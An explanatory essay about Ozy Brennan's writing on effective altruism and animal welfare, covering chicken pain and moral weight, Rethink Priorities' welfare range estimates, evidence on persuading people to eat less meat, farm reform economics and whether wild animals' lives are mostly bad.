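# Ozy Brennan on animal welfare and effective altruism

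## Ozy Brennan and the causes of effective altruism

Ozy Brennan writes the blog Thing of Things and has worked as a researcher on wild-animal welfare, the study of wild animals' quality of life and how to improve it. Many of Brennan's posts concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Effective altruists focus most of their money and work on a few broad problems, called cause areas. These include global poverty, animal welfare, and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Brennan has written about all three.

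Thing of Things began on WordPress, and Brennan moved it to the newsletter platform Substack in 2021. In *EA Blog Recommendation*, Gaensbauer (2022) urged other effective altruists to read it, largely because of Brennan's background. Brennan had lived in conservative parts of the United States and in the San Francisco Bay Area, had belonged to both social justice and effective altruist circles, and had done paid research on wild animals for six years while keeping up with development economics.

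That research started at Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which had three part-time researchers and a $30,000 grant, according to its retrospective on 2017. The team dated its launch to June 2017, although the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on its successor, Wild Animal Initiative, dates the project to 2016. Within six months the team had published exploratory papers on lethal methods of controlling animal populations and on euthanizing elderly elephants, and had finished reviews of parasites and disease in the wild and of ways to measure wild animals' suffering. Brennan drafted a proposal for making "welfare biology" an academic discipline, and admitted in a post on the team's blog that nobody there knew whether any cost-effective way to reduce wild animals' suffering existed. Brennan's report on wildlife contraception followed in December 2018.

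A month later the group merged with another small organisation, Utility Farm. In its announcement, Wild Animal Initiative (2019) explained that the two had similar values and had been doing overlapping work. If Gaensbauer's count of six years is right, Brennan's research continued well past the merger. But in an undated comment about insect numbers on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan, who posts there as ozymandias, says they have not followed the field closely for many years. Their recent remarks on wild animals are probably best read as those of a former specialist.

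On August 6, 2026, Brennan (2026) announced in *Linkpost for August* that they would be writing the Effective Altruism Newsletter "for the next while".

### Three causes and one way of comparing them

Newcomers to effective altruism often wonder how its parts are related. Brennan addressed this question in a series of posts, which were all on their blog by July 2025 and which they then republished on the Forum. In the introduction, *Effective Altruism: An Unmanifesto* (2025), they identify the movement by describing three groups. One helps the global poor, mostly through public health programmes that have done well in randomized trials. Another works for farmed animals through companies and legislatures, and also cares about "weird groups of animals like insects and wild animals". The third worries that artificial intelligence will kill everyone.

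Brennan thinks official definitions of effective altruism don't explain this combination of causes, because nearly everyone would agree with using evidence to help people. In *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2019), Brennan had already complained that such definitions were vague. The later series is meant as anthropology, and in it Brennan asks what effective altruists believe that other people tend not to. Brennan's answer is four beliefs: that we shouldn't care about some strangers more than others because of arbitrary group membership, that we should think with numbers, that we don't yet know what we are doing but can work it out together, and that we can do hard things.

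Effective altruism includes animals because of its belief about strangers. In *Moral Circle Expansionism* (2025), Brennan starts from a 2021 study that asked people how obliged they felt to show moral concern for various targets, and sorts the answers by eye into six circles (a division they admit is "kind of fake"). Dogs are in the third circle, with admirable people and random strangers from one's own country. Wild animals are in the fourth, animals that people eat are in the fifth with trees, and pests are in the last with evil people. An animal's place depends mostly on its use to humans, and then on its charm. Brennan calls this ordering nonsense from any well-thought-out philosophical standpoint, and says they have read numerous books on animal ethics and found no author who defends caring more about cute animals than about others. They suspect that speciesism is usually more about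 favouring some animals over others, such as dogs over pigs, than about favouring humans over all other animals.

Brennan describes effective altruists as having an inner circle of family and close friends, a second circle of acquaintances, and a third of everyone else. Within the third circle, they try to follow what the philosopher Peter Singer calls equal consideration of interests, which means that equally important interests count equally, whatever the species of the beings who have them.

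A companion post, *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism* (2025), describes the rest of the moral outlook. Effective altruists judge an action mainly by its effects, aim for the best possible effects, and count something as good only if it is good for someone. On this view, an intact ecosystem is valuable only for what it does for the people who use it and the animals who live there. Conservation and wild-animal welfare can therefore call for different actions.

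To choose between causes, effective altruists ask about importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the Forum's entry on the *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into the foundation Open Philanthropy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later adopted a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt in which the three factors multiply:

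*good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)*

The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. Neglectedness is the least intuitive of the three. An extra million dollars increases the resources of a ten-million-dollar field by 10%, but those of a billion-dollar field by only 0.1%. If the two problems are equally important and respond equally well to the same percentage increase in resources, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

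Brennan concedes in *Effective Altruism: Importance, Tractability, Neglectedness*, another post in the series, that hardly anyone fills in the whole equation and that people treat it as a habit of mind instead. Importance combines how many beings a problem affects with how badly it affects them, and in Brennan's experience it usually determines which broad cause a person picks. Disagreements within a cause tend to be about tractability and "can get vicious". Several of Brennan's examples come from animal advocacy, such as whether any significant part of the population can become vegan, and whether welfare reforms (changes in law or company policy that improve farmed animals' conditions without ending their use) help animals in the long run or make people comfortable with eating meat. Looking up numbers will not settle these questions, because the answers depend on how one thinks society works.

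Neglectedness can also be misleading. Governments and charities spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the global poor, but Brennan points out that much of the money goes on the wrong things and that cheap, proven programmes still need funds. Effective altruists have continued to fund these programmes at a growing scale. The Forum's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) for August reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is raising its 2026 allocation to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. In 2017, by contrast, three people were studying wild animals on $30,000. Even so large a gap isn't an overwhelming case for sending the next dollar to wild animals because, as Brennan explains, a very young cause may have no organisation able to spend the money well. Until a few years ago, they write, wild-animal welfare mainly needed competent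 people to start new groups.

Brennan also quotes a political objection to the whole approach from the socialist writer Nathan J. Robinson, who complains that effective altruism's leading thinkers give little thought to mass movements. People on the left see a movement's size as a reason to join, because they think only large numbers of people can shift power, while effective altruists take it as a sign that the problem probably has enough people working on it already. Brennan thinks this is the core disagreement between the two camps and doesn't try to settle it. Robinson's argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of animals, because farming laws need votes to pass.

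### Factory farming, sentience and moral weight

Animal welfare is one of the three causes mostly because of factory farming, the practice of raising animals in dense confinement to produce meat, eggs or milk as cheaply as possible. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that countries should aim for a global ban on industrial animal agriculture by 2050, for the sake of animal welfare, public health and the environment. His term is somewhat broader than factory farming, since the ban would also cover large cattle operations.

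The strength of the animal-welfare part of that case depends on how much each animal counts. The usual starting point is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch traces its moral role to Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Birch thinks a being that can feel pain or pleasure deserves moral concern even if it has no language or rationality.

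Sentience determines whether an animal is included in the calculation. Its welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, determines how much it can gain or lose, and is usually given as a fraction of the human range. Moral weight is how much the animal's welfare counts in a decision, relative to a human's.

Suppose a hen's welfare range is 0.2, a fifth of a human's (the figures here are invented for illustration). A cage that makes her worse off by half her range lowers her welfare by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on the human scale, as much as an illness that makes a person worse off by a tenth of their range for the same length of time. Someone who is only 50 percent sure that hens are sentient would halve that to an expected loss of 0.05. For twenty caged hens, the expected loss is 1, the whole distance between the best and worst a human can feel.

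This example assumes that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it, so the hen's moral weight, if she is sentient, equals her welfare range. Not everyone accepts that assumption. The Forum post *Moral circles* distinguishes between caring less about a being because it has a lower capacity for welfare and caring less because it has a lower moral status. Someone who believed hens had half the moral status of humans would reduce the hen's weight further, from 0.2 to 0.1.

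Brennan accepts the reason about capacity but rejects the one about status, since killing Chewbacca would not be fine just because he is a Wookiee. Shrimp may have no capacity for well-being, and if they have some, Brennan thinks it is less than a human's. Brennan borrows an analogy from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which well-being is water and some individuals are larger buckets than others, and recommends the organisation's estimates of moral weight for various species as "crude but useful". It is less clear whether a simpler mind has less capacity for pain, and Brennan had already written an essay on animal suffering subtitled "Like us, probably".

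### Essays, comments and linkposts

Brennan has never set out their views on animals in one long work. The essay subtitled *What Is It Like For Animals To Suffer* was online by July 2022, when Gaensbauer listed it. Other posts comment on research or appeal to readers. One appeal, *Americans: call your senators today to stop the Save Our Bacon Act*, dates from May 2026, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. Brennan also took part in a panel on building support for wild-animal work at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco in June 2018, and in an interview on the ethics of how people treat animals for the Manhattan Institute's podcast *Institutionalized* (2023).

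In the 2025 series, Brennan mostly describes other people's views. They warn in the introduction that no effective altruist, themselves included, believes everything in the series. Sentences that begin "effective altruists think" describe the movement, and it is safe to attribute an opinion to Brennan only where they write "I", as they do about shrimps.

Much of Brennan's recent writing on animals appears in monthly linkposts, which are blog posts that collect links to other people's articles, with a short summary or comment on each. The links are grouped under headings such as "Global Poverty", "Animal Advocacy" and "Existential Risk". These posts need careful reading because a summary of someone else's argument can look like Brennan's own view. The only entry under the animal heading in August 2026 opens with the unqualified statement that a good intervention for wild animals is persistent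 and reversible, and gives the source, Wild Animal Initiative, in brackets. Brennan summarizes the argument without giving a verdict. They evidently found it worth sharing, but that does not amount to endorsing it.

Brennan's own views are usually easy to identify. In the same linkpost, they say they consider passing off AI text as human writing "both lying and fraud". Elsewhere, after reporting that the Trump administration had cut HIV prevention aimed at the groups most at risk, Brennan sarcastically calls the decision "very sensible and not misguided at all". Brennan uses the label "Particularly Good" to recommend an article, which doesn't mean they agree with every claim in it.

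In some entries, it is unclear whether a point is Brennan's or the linked author's. One entry, which Brennan filed under existential risk although it concerns animals, links to a Sandcastles Blog piece arguing that an AI trained to have good character may be better for animals than one that does whatever its user wants. Brennan also writes that humans rarely think animal cruelty is good after moral reflection, and that the same might apply to AIs. This could be the blog's reasoning or Brennan's gloss on it, so it is safer to credit the linked author.

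The newsletter will be still weaker evidence of what Brennan thinks. Brennan has promised to cover all the important news there "even if it bores me personally", so an item's inclusion won't even show that they found it interesting.

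## Does a simpler mind make pain matter less?

Brennan's essay *What Is It Like for Animals to Suffer?* discusses the common view that animals' welfare deserves a lower priority because their minds are simpler. An animal may be unable to understand the future, reason abstractly, or reflect on her own thoughts and feelings (metacognition), and her pleasures may be less complex than a human's.

Brennan replies by describing 10-out-of-10 pain, which is so intense that the sufferer can't think or care about anything except relief and begs to be allowed to die. Brennan has been in such pain and says it was probably the worst experience of their life. Nothing about it was complex ("I just hurt," they write). While it lasted, they weren't particularly capable of understanding the future, had little ability to reflect on their feelings, and would probably have done badly on an IQ test.

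The argument has four steps:

1. A human in extreme pain loses most of the use of foresight, metacognition and abstract reasoning.
2. The pain is no less terrible for that.
3. So these abilities are not what makes extreme pain terrible.
4. A chicken in extreme pain lacks the same abilities, so her experience is probably the same as a human's.

Brennan applies this to three cases from chicken farming. One bird grows so fast that his legs are broken for his entire life. Another dies in a macerator, a grinding machine that hatcheries use to kill unwanted chicks. A third reaches a slaughterhouse's scalding tank alive and drowns in water at 130°F (54°C). Brennan thinks a human in each bird's position would have the same experience.

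Brennan's claim is bolder than Bentham's. On Bentham's view, a chicken's pain counts, but perhaps much less than a human's. If Brennan's argument works, the worst pain matters no less in a chicken than in a human.

### What extreme pain shows

The first step has support beyond Brennan's memory. Rethink Priorities argues in *Dimensions of pain workshop summary and updated conclusions* that severe pain probably evolved to leave an individual little will to do anything except escape it, because such pain usually means that catastrophe is close. In *The pain echo chamber*, a review of research on pain in captive animals, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2026) report that sufficiently intense pain can monopolize an animal's attention and impair its memory.

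Brennan's description is slightly at odds with the first step. A person needs some idea of death and of the next moment to beg for death because it would be better than one more moment of pain. The pain is what makes death attractive, so a critic who replied that what little foresight remains is part of the horror would seem to have a weak defence.

The main gap in the argument is between the third step and the fourth. A human in agony can't use abstract reasoning but still has the brain that makes it possible, and that same brain produces the pain. Perhaps a brain that could never reason can't hurt as much, and the fact that agony stops humans from reasoning doesn't rule this out. Brennan doubts that their "theoretical capacity for abstract reasoning" affects the experience at all. They may well be right, but other features of a human brain could still affect it.

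Andy Masley, in *Animal suffering isn't pretend*, describes and rejects a cruder version of this worry, the half-conscious belief that stupidity dulls animals' suffering so much that it never gets worse than mild human suffering. One of the hosts of the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp raised a more careful version, suggesting that smaller animals have smaller brains and so less ability to feel. The guest, the philosopher Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities, asked what the evidence for that correlation was.

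There isn't much evidence on either side. In an earlier report, Rethink Priorities found no good objective way to measure how intense animals' experiences are. It concluded that some kinds of cognitive sophistication seem to go with more intense feeling and others with less, and that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity. That similarity supports Brennan's case for pigs more than for chickens, which aren't mammals.

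The essay also assumes that chickens can feel, which is fairly safe. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document from Rethink Priorities, gives a median estimate of 0.90 for the probability that chickens are sentient, and a 5th percentile of 0.63. Sentience is more likely than not even at the lower figure, and the disagreement is mostly about how intensely chickens feel.

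### Pain short of agony

Brennan's three examples don't fit the argument equally well. Scalding is presumably as close to 10 out of 10 as a chicken gets, but it is over quickly, and most birds are dead before they reach the tank. Fast growth affects far more birds. According to the Prindle Institute (2025), around 9 billion chickens are killed each year to feed Americans, and breeding has tripled the standard bird's size since the 1950s, causing lameness, heart failure and debilitating pain. Brennan (2026) wrote in *Linkpost for April* that, "even as an animal advocate", they were shocked by a chart comparing today's chickens with those of 1957.

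A lame chicken may be in pain for much of its short life, but for most of that time the pain is probably well below the level at which a person can no longer think. The essay doesn't address the separate problem of how weeks of such pain compare with a minute of agony.

When pain is less extreme, a complex mind can make it worse or easier to bear. Someone with a broken leg may lie awake dreading the loss of a job, or remember the accident for years. But they also know that the cast will come off in six weeks, and can read a book in the meantime. We can't use Brennan's argument to compare a chicken's ordinary discomfort with a human's, because it depends on pain so bad that a person can neither dread the future nor read a book.

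Some people who defend animals argue that an animal may suffer *more* than a human from the same injury, because the animal can't know that the pain will end. Brennan doesn't make this reply in the essay. Some indirect support comes from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, who cite evidence that unpredictable or uncontrollable threats increase sensitivity to pain, and a human study in which people who pressed a button to start their own pain relief reported less pain than people who had someone else start it. But an animal that can't anticipate relief also can't brood on a diagnosis. And if Brennan is right about extreme pain, a human in agony gets little comfort from knowing that it will end. The reply is therefore most useful for moderate pain, where Brennan's argument no longer applies.

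Richard Dawkins has offered a different reason why simple minds might suffer more: a less intelligent animal may need stronger pain to learn to avoid danger. This is speculation about evolution, and nobody has a way to measure how strong that pain is.

Brennan's April linkpost includes research from 2026 that bears on moderate pain. Brennan writes that farmed animals might experience more pain than we think, because pain hurts less if you're otherwise happy and more if you're stressed and miserable, but doesn't assess the claim. The link goes to Rethink Priorities, and the research is almost certainly *The pain echo chamber*, a review whose findings Cynthia Schuck-Paim previewed in November 2025 at a Rethink Priorities webinar, *Errors in estimating pain in factory-farmed animals*.

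Some of its best evidence comes from chickens. Researchers inflamed birds' joints, which made the birds limp and put less weight on the bad leg. The limp disappeared when hungry birds began to feed, more completely after 24 hours without food than after four, and they walked normally for up to half an hour while feeding. Broody hens stopped limping while they built nests or sat on eggs. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, brought the signs of pain back, so the birds were apparently producing their own painkillers and not just ignoring the leg. Similarly, after surgery, rodents in enriched housing gave themselves less pain relief than those in barren cages.

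A bird in a barren cage has little chance to trigger this natural relief, because she can't forage, nest or move about much. Chronic stress and poor sleep promote inflammation, which sensitizes nerves. Repeated pain can also make neurons in the spinal cord more excitable, until even a light touch hurts. The evidence that company helps is less consistent. One study found some signs that calves with a companion recovered better from having their horn buds removed, while another found no benefit.

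Schuck (2026) says in *Why pain in barren farming systems is worse than commonly recognized* that the evidence doesn't yet allow anyone to quantify the overall effect on farms. The research compares an injured chicken in a barren cage with the same chicken in better conditions. It doesn't show that chickens feel as much as humans, who also hurt more when stressed. The finding matters most for long, moderate pain such as lameness, since pain already at its maximum can't get worse. Better housing may also make an injury hurt less even if it doesn't prevent the injury, a benefit of welfare reforms that standard assessments miss.

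### Equal pain and unequal weight

Even if a chicken's agony is as intense as a human's, someone could still say that the human's counts for more because it is a human's. Brennan's essay doesn't argue against this view. Brennan rejects differences in moral status, but that is a separate premise, and without it the conclusion that the two experiences matter equally doesn't follow from their being the same.

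Philosophers call the opposing position hierarchicalism. Rethink Priorities calls it very hard to defend and points to the many critical reviews of hierarchicalism's most systematic defence. Bad reviews don't refute a position, and many people will find it obvious that they should save a person from torture before a hen. But some of that intuition may come from consequences that last longer than the pain. A tortured person may have nightmares for decades and never return to work. We can count these harms without giving the person's pain itself more weight than the hen's.

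Killing a person destroys plans and projects that a chicken doesn't have. Brennan's argument is about what pain feels like, so it has no bearing on whether this makes a person's death worse than a chicken's. A reader could accept the whole essay and still think that killing a chicken painlessly is a minor wrong, or not wrong at all.

### Rethink Priorities' numbers

Brennan's essay compares the experiences by imagining them, while Rethink Priorities tried to compare them using evidence. Fischer's (2023) post, *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, reports the results for 11 farmed species.

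No instrument measures how intensely an animal feels, so the team began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or letting them compare options on a common scale. They then listed over 100 traits that might vary with those functions. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species and combined the results in several models, using simulations to produce a range of estimates. Finally, they adjusted for the probability of sentience and for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do.

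The median welfare range for chickens is 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. At the median, a chicken's best and worst experiences are roughly a third as intense as a human's. Rethink Priorities explains that the figure compares intensities at a given time and that humans live much longer, so it doesn't imply that three chickens are worth one person.

Rethink Priorities' median estimate for chickens is hard to reconcile with Brennan's essay. Rethink Priorities assumes that a human's best and worst states are equally far from neutral, say +50 and −50, which makes the human range 100. If a chicken's worst pain were as bad as a human's, her range would be at least 50, or 0.5 of the human range, even if she could feel no pleasure. The median is lower than that, although 0.5 is well within the estimate's uncertainty. Several of the traits in the models are also signs of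 complex thought or decision-making, which Brennan thinks are irrelevant to agony. Fischer partly agrees with Brennan. He doubts that many of humans' impressive abilities make much difference to how intense their feelings are, and suspects that they mainly give people a greater variety of feelings.

The estimates assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting it might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. Assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, the organisation is 65 percent confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It calls the numbers placeholders and says nobody should be very confident in any of them. Fischer still stood by the project's headline result in *New Open Access Book*, which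 announced a later book about it. Fischer wrote that many farmed animals "can probably have pains that aren't that much less intense" than humans' worst.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman finds the work interesting but puts very little weight on its conclusions. In *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023), he suspects that people rarely study animals' moral weight in depth unless they already think it is high. Those who think humans matter far more work on poverty or global catastrophes instead, and a junior researcher with average views will be surrounded by colleagues who value animals highly. Kaufman predicts that a research group not selected for caring about animals would reach results much less favorable to animals. This bias matters little when donors choose between two animal charities, but it could change the answer when they compare animals with humans.

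Nobody has run Kaufman's experiment, and his neutral group might be biased too, since most of its members would presumably eat chicken and so have a reason to hope that chickens don't feel much. Rethink Priorities also made some choices that lowered its estimates. It treated missing data as evidence against animals, and it left out a model that critics could have called biased in animals' favour. But the literature review turned up few negative results, and Rethink Priorities accepts that this may justify a discount of 25 to 50 percent, though it thinks 90 percent would be unreasonable. Deciding which models and traits to include takes a good deal of judgement, and the bias Kaufman describes would affect those decisions.

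### A hundred chickens

How much these disagreements matter depends on the choice being made. Suppose we can either change a slaughterhouse in a way that spares 100 chickens an hour of agony each, or spare one person an hour of agony. The table shows how many human hours the chickens' 100 hours equal at three different weights.

| Weight of a chicken's agony | Where the weight comes from | Value of sparing 100 chickens |
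|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brennan's essay, taken at face value | 100 human hours |
| 0.33 | Rethink Priorities' median | 33 human hours |
| 0.003 | A sceptic about a hundred times below that median | 0.3 human hours (18 minutes) |

Sparing the chickens does more good than sparing the person if the weight given to a chicken's pain is above 0.01. Brennan's weight and Rethink Priorities' differ by a factor of three, but sparing the chickens does far more good on either. At a tenth of Rethink Priorities' weight, the chickens' pain would still count as 3.3 hours. At a weight of 0.003, sparing the person would do more good.

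Doubts about whether chickens are sentient can't by themselves produce a weight as low as 0.003. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability that they are sentient below 30 percent. Someone who accepts that minimum and still uses 0.003 has to believe that a sentient chicken's agony counts for about a hundredth as much as a human's, either because it is that much less intense or because chickens have a lower moral status.

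Even a sceptic may not be certain of that. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the right weight is 0.003 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.33. Her average weight is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.036, which makes the hundred chickens worth 3.6 human hours. If she is willing to act on averages, she should spare the chickens even though she thinks Rethink Priorities is probably wrong.

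## What helps farmed and wild animals

Improving conditions for animals is harder in practice than in that hypothetical slaughterhouse example, because advocates have to persuade people to buy less meat or get farms to treat animals better. The evidence that persuasion works is weaker than it looked a few years ago.

### Persuading people to eat less meat

Brennan's June 2022 post *A meta-analysis of convincing people to go vegan* is about a study that pools the results of many others into one estimate. Brennan writes in the subtitle that encouraging people to eat less meat makes them eat less meat, "with big caveats", but doesn't name the study there. It was probably *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (2021), by Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, which reached the same conclusion.

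Mathur and colleagues looked for studies of appeals to eat less meat that mentioned or showed farm animals, such as leaflets about factory farms or photographs of a meat dish beside the animal it came from. They pooled 100 estimates from 34 articles, with 24,817 participants. On average, the appeals made people 22 percent more likely to have low meat consumption. If 50 out of 100 people who saw no appeal had low meat consumption, about 61 out of 100 who saw one would.

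However, many of these people had only said that they intended to eat less meat. Fifty-seven of the 100 estimates used participants' plans, and another 41 used their own reports of what they had eaten. Only two measured behaviour directly, one by how much ham people ate when researchers offered them some and the other by how many of the meals they bought contained meat. About half of the studies measured the outcome immediately after the appeal. Someone who has just read about pigs in crates can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and Mathur and colleagues rated 68 of the estimates as at high risk of this kind of bias.

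Brennan's title needs a caveat too. Only seven of the interventions simply told people to go vegan, and 43 made no recommendation at all.

Mathur later worked on a stricter review, *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025). It included only randomized controlled trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. Each trial needed at least 25 people in both the treatment and the control group or, if researchers had assigned whole groups such as school classes, at least ten of those groups. These rules left 35 papers, covering 112 interventions and about 87,000 people.

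The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's consumption normally varies. If it were five meat meals a week (an invented figure), the average intervention would remove about one meal every three weeks. Appeals to health and the environment had slightly larger effects, 0.08 and 0.09, while appeals to animal welfare had an effect of only 0.03, or about one meal every seven weeks. When Green and colleagues corrected the overall average for the tendency to publish successes rather than failures, it fell to 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

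This supports the most obvious caveats about the earlier study. Nine of its ten largest effects were on intentions, which often fail to predict behaviour. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose from 0.07 to 0.20. Effects were particularly large in some studies that were small or measured outcomes immediately. The later evidence supports the second half of Brennan's subtitle better than the first.

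The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, commissioned at least two evaluations of the stricter review in 2025. The anonymous reviewer in *Evaluation 1* (2025) thought the statistics were strong but objected that the team had searched Google Scholar and earlier reviews instead of the standard bibliographic databases. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, was harsher, criticizing the paper for excluding small studies, mishandling missing data and guessing many effect sizes. Those guesses presumably include the rule of entering 0.01 whenever a study reported no effect but gave no usable numbers. These problems could shift the average effect somewhat, but they don't make intentions a better guide to what people eat.

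A tiny effect could still be worth paying for, since leaflets are cheap, but only if it is really above zero.

Interventions aimed only at red and processed meat did much better, at 0.25. The trials didn't measure whether people ate more of other animals instead, but Green and colleagues think they probably did. A cow yields far more meat than a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with chicken causes more animals to be farmed, and probably in worse conditions.

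Brennan had doubts about changing diets well before either review. At the 2018 panel in San Francisco, they said it is hard to get people to make personal sacrifices such as going vegan. They preferred to ask people to write to their representatives, which takes very little effort and can change the rules for everyone.

### Changing farms

Most of what Brennan wrote about farm reform in their 2026 linkposts briefly summarizes other people's work without evaluating it. The most general argument comes from Lewis Bollard, who has long directed grants for farmed animals at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In Brennan's summary, Bollard argues that farms are cruel because cruelty is profitable, although most people dislike knowing that their food comes from animals treated cruelly. Bollard considers this a collective action problem, in which people and companies acting separately produce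 a result that almost nobody wants.

Suppose that eggs from caged hens cost $2 a dozen and eggs from uncaged hens cost $2.50. A farmer who removes the cages has to charge more and loses customers to farmers who keep them. A shopper who pays the extra 50 cents improves life for a fraction of one hen. If a law makes every farmer remove the cages, no farmer can undercut the others by keeping them. Each shopper then pays the extra 50 cents, and all the hens get better conditions. A shopper can therefore consistently vote for a ban on cages and buy the cheapest eggs until it passes.

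This may also help explain why appeals to animal welfare change people's stated intentions more than what they eat. But people can dislike cruelty and still not dislike it enough to pay to end it. Bollard's argument requires that most of them would accept the higher price if everyone else had to pay it too, and a shopper's discomfort doesn't prove that.

A reform that covers the entire industry also has to help the animals. In the same April linkpost, Brennan reports Rethink Priorities' finding that there is surprisingly little evidence on whether electrical stunning is humane for fish, and that many species may still feel pain afterwards. Stunning is supposed to make a fish unconscious before slaughter, but an electric current can also paralyse a fish that is still conscious, so a worker who sees it lying still can't tell whether it feels the knife. If a law required a method that only paralysed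 the fish, every producer would have to pay for equipment that didn't help them. That is a reason to test the equipment on each species before requiring it by law, but not much of a reason to leave fish unstunned, since unstunned fish feel their deaths anyway.

Imports can also weaken welfare reforms. If one country bans cages and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour's farmers can undercut those subject to the ban, and some of the hens end up in cages abroad. Brennan (2026), in *Linkpost for June*, passes on an argument from the blog Social Problems Are Like Maths that making it easier to build factory farms can improve animal welfare if it means that more animals live in developed countries with stricter rules.

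The argument works if the new farms mostly replace worse ones. But they might also make meat and eggs cheaper, in which case people will buy more and farmers will raise more animals. Suppose a hen suffers 10 units on a foreign farm and 6 on a domestic one (again, invented numbers). Replacing a foreign hen with a domestic one prevents 4 units of suffering, while each additional hen adds 6. If the new farms replace 300 foreign hens, they prevent 1,200 units, so they reduce total suffering only if they add fewer than 200 hens.

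The result therefore depends on the gap between the two countries' standards. If the domestic hen suffers 9 units instead of 6, then 300 moved hens save only 300 units, and 34 additional hens are enough to make things worse. An advocate would need to know how much welfare differs between the two countries' farms, since a developed country doesn't necessarily have strict rules. Brennan's one-sentence summary includes the necessary "if", and nothing in it suggests that they want more factory farms in general.

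### Building support for wild animals

Farm reformers know what they want to change, but it is less clear how to help wild animals. On the 2018 panel, Brennan, who then worked at Wild-Animal Suffering Research, wasn't sure that any existing way of helping wild animals was as cost-effective as the best charities for farmed animals or the global poor. They were optimistic that this would change.

The panel was about how to win people over in the meantime. Brennan's advice was mostly to be honest, including about the flaws in your own position. Brennan thought effective altruism existed largely because other charities had tried to maximize donations instead of telling the truth about their work, so its members had a special duty not to do the same. They also liked to raise the usual objections before the audience did, explaining that nobody was about to re-engineer lions to eat grass and that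 years of research would come first.

Brennan rejected the objection that suffering in the wild is natural. Malaria is natural too, Brennan replied, as is the death of half of all children before the age of five, and it is speciesist to fight natural evils only when they happen to humans. Brennan also argued against leaving nature alone, because humans have already changed it almost everywhere and can only choose whether to consider the animals when they intervene. For example, sheep farming turned forests in the Scottish Highlands into open land, and every new city changes the lives of the animals around it.

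This reply works against the idea of untouched nature, but less well against the more modest worry that deliberate attempts to help will go wrong more often than they succeed. Brennan partly accepted that worry. They had just written a long paper on supplemental feeding, which is many people's first idea for helping hungry animals, and concluded that it probably does harm in most cases. The panel didn't discuss the reasons, but one likely problem is that well-fed animals have more young, who then compete for the same food. Still, Brennan thought ecologists can make useful predictions, since conservation would be impossible otherwise.

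Brennan wanted wildlife managers to add the welfare of individual animals to their existing goals of conservation and human benefit. This would need researchers who care about that welfare, because studies done for farmers or human medicine tend to skip the most important questions. It would also need governments, which run wildlife refuges and often listen to scientists. Brennan had found philosophers and, to their puzzlement, economists more receptive than natural scientists.

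Brennan also thought advocates needed concrete examples of changes that are fairly certain to help, such as keeping cats indoors and cleaning bird feeders. Many people will lose interest in wild animals if all they can do is tell others to care about them. But Brennan wanted advocates to ask less for individual actions and more for political ones, such as writing to Congress about expanding the use of humane insecticides.

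### Are most wild lives bad?

Some advocates believe that wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, so that most of their lives are not worth living. Their main argument is based on how animals reproduce. In a stable population, each pair has on average two offspring that survive to breed, so if a fish lays 1,000 eggs in her life, about 998 of the young die before breeding. If a typical animal starves or gets eaten soon after hatching, it experiences little besides dying. These animals greatly outnumber the survivors, so suffering seems bound to exceed enjoyment.

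The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made this argument in 1995 and offered a mathematical proof based on assumptions about how evolution shapes feelings. He called the result the Buddhist Premise. In 2019, Ng and Zach Freitas-Groff published a correction. Freitas-Groff explains in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019) that the proof contained an error and that the balance can go either way in the corrected model.

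In the model, feelings are useful to an animal but also have drawbacks, such as using energy, and the drawbacks of suffering grow as an animal becomes more likely to experience it. When nearly every newborn dies, severe suffering uses a lot of energy and does little to help the animal's genes spread, so evolution should make it milder. Whether suffering exceeds enjoyment therefore depends on how bad early deaths are as well as how many there are. Suppose that 99 animals die young for each one that survives, and that the survivor enjoys 100 units of happiness. If each early death involves 2 units of suffering, the total is 198, and suffering exceeds enjoyment. If each involves half a unit, the total is 49.5, and enjoyment is greater.

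Freitas-Groff says that suffering may well predominate anyway, and that both versions of the model are probably deeply flawed. One reader suggested in a comment on the post that if suffering drives animals to save themselves, harsh environments might instead favour those that suffer most. The correction matters mainly because many writers cite the 1995 paper, or cite several sources that all rely on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

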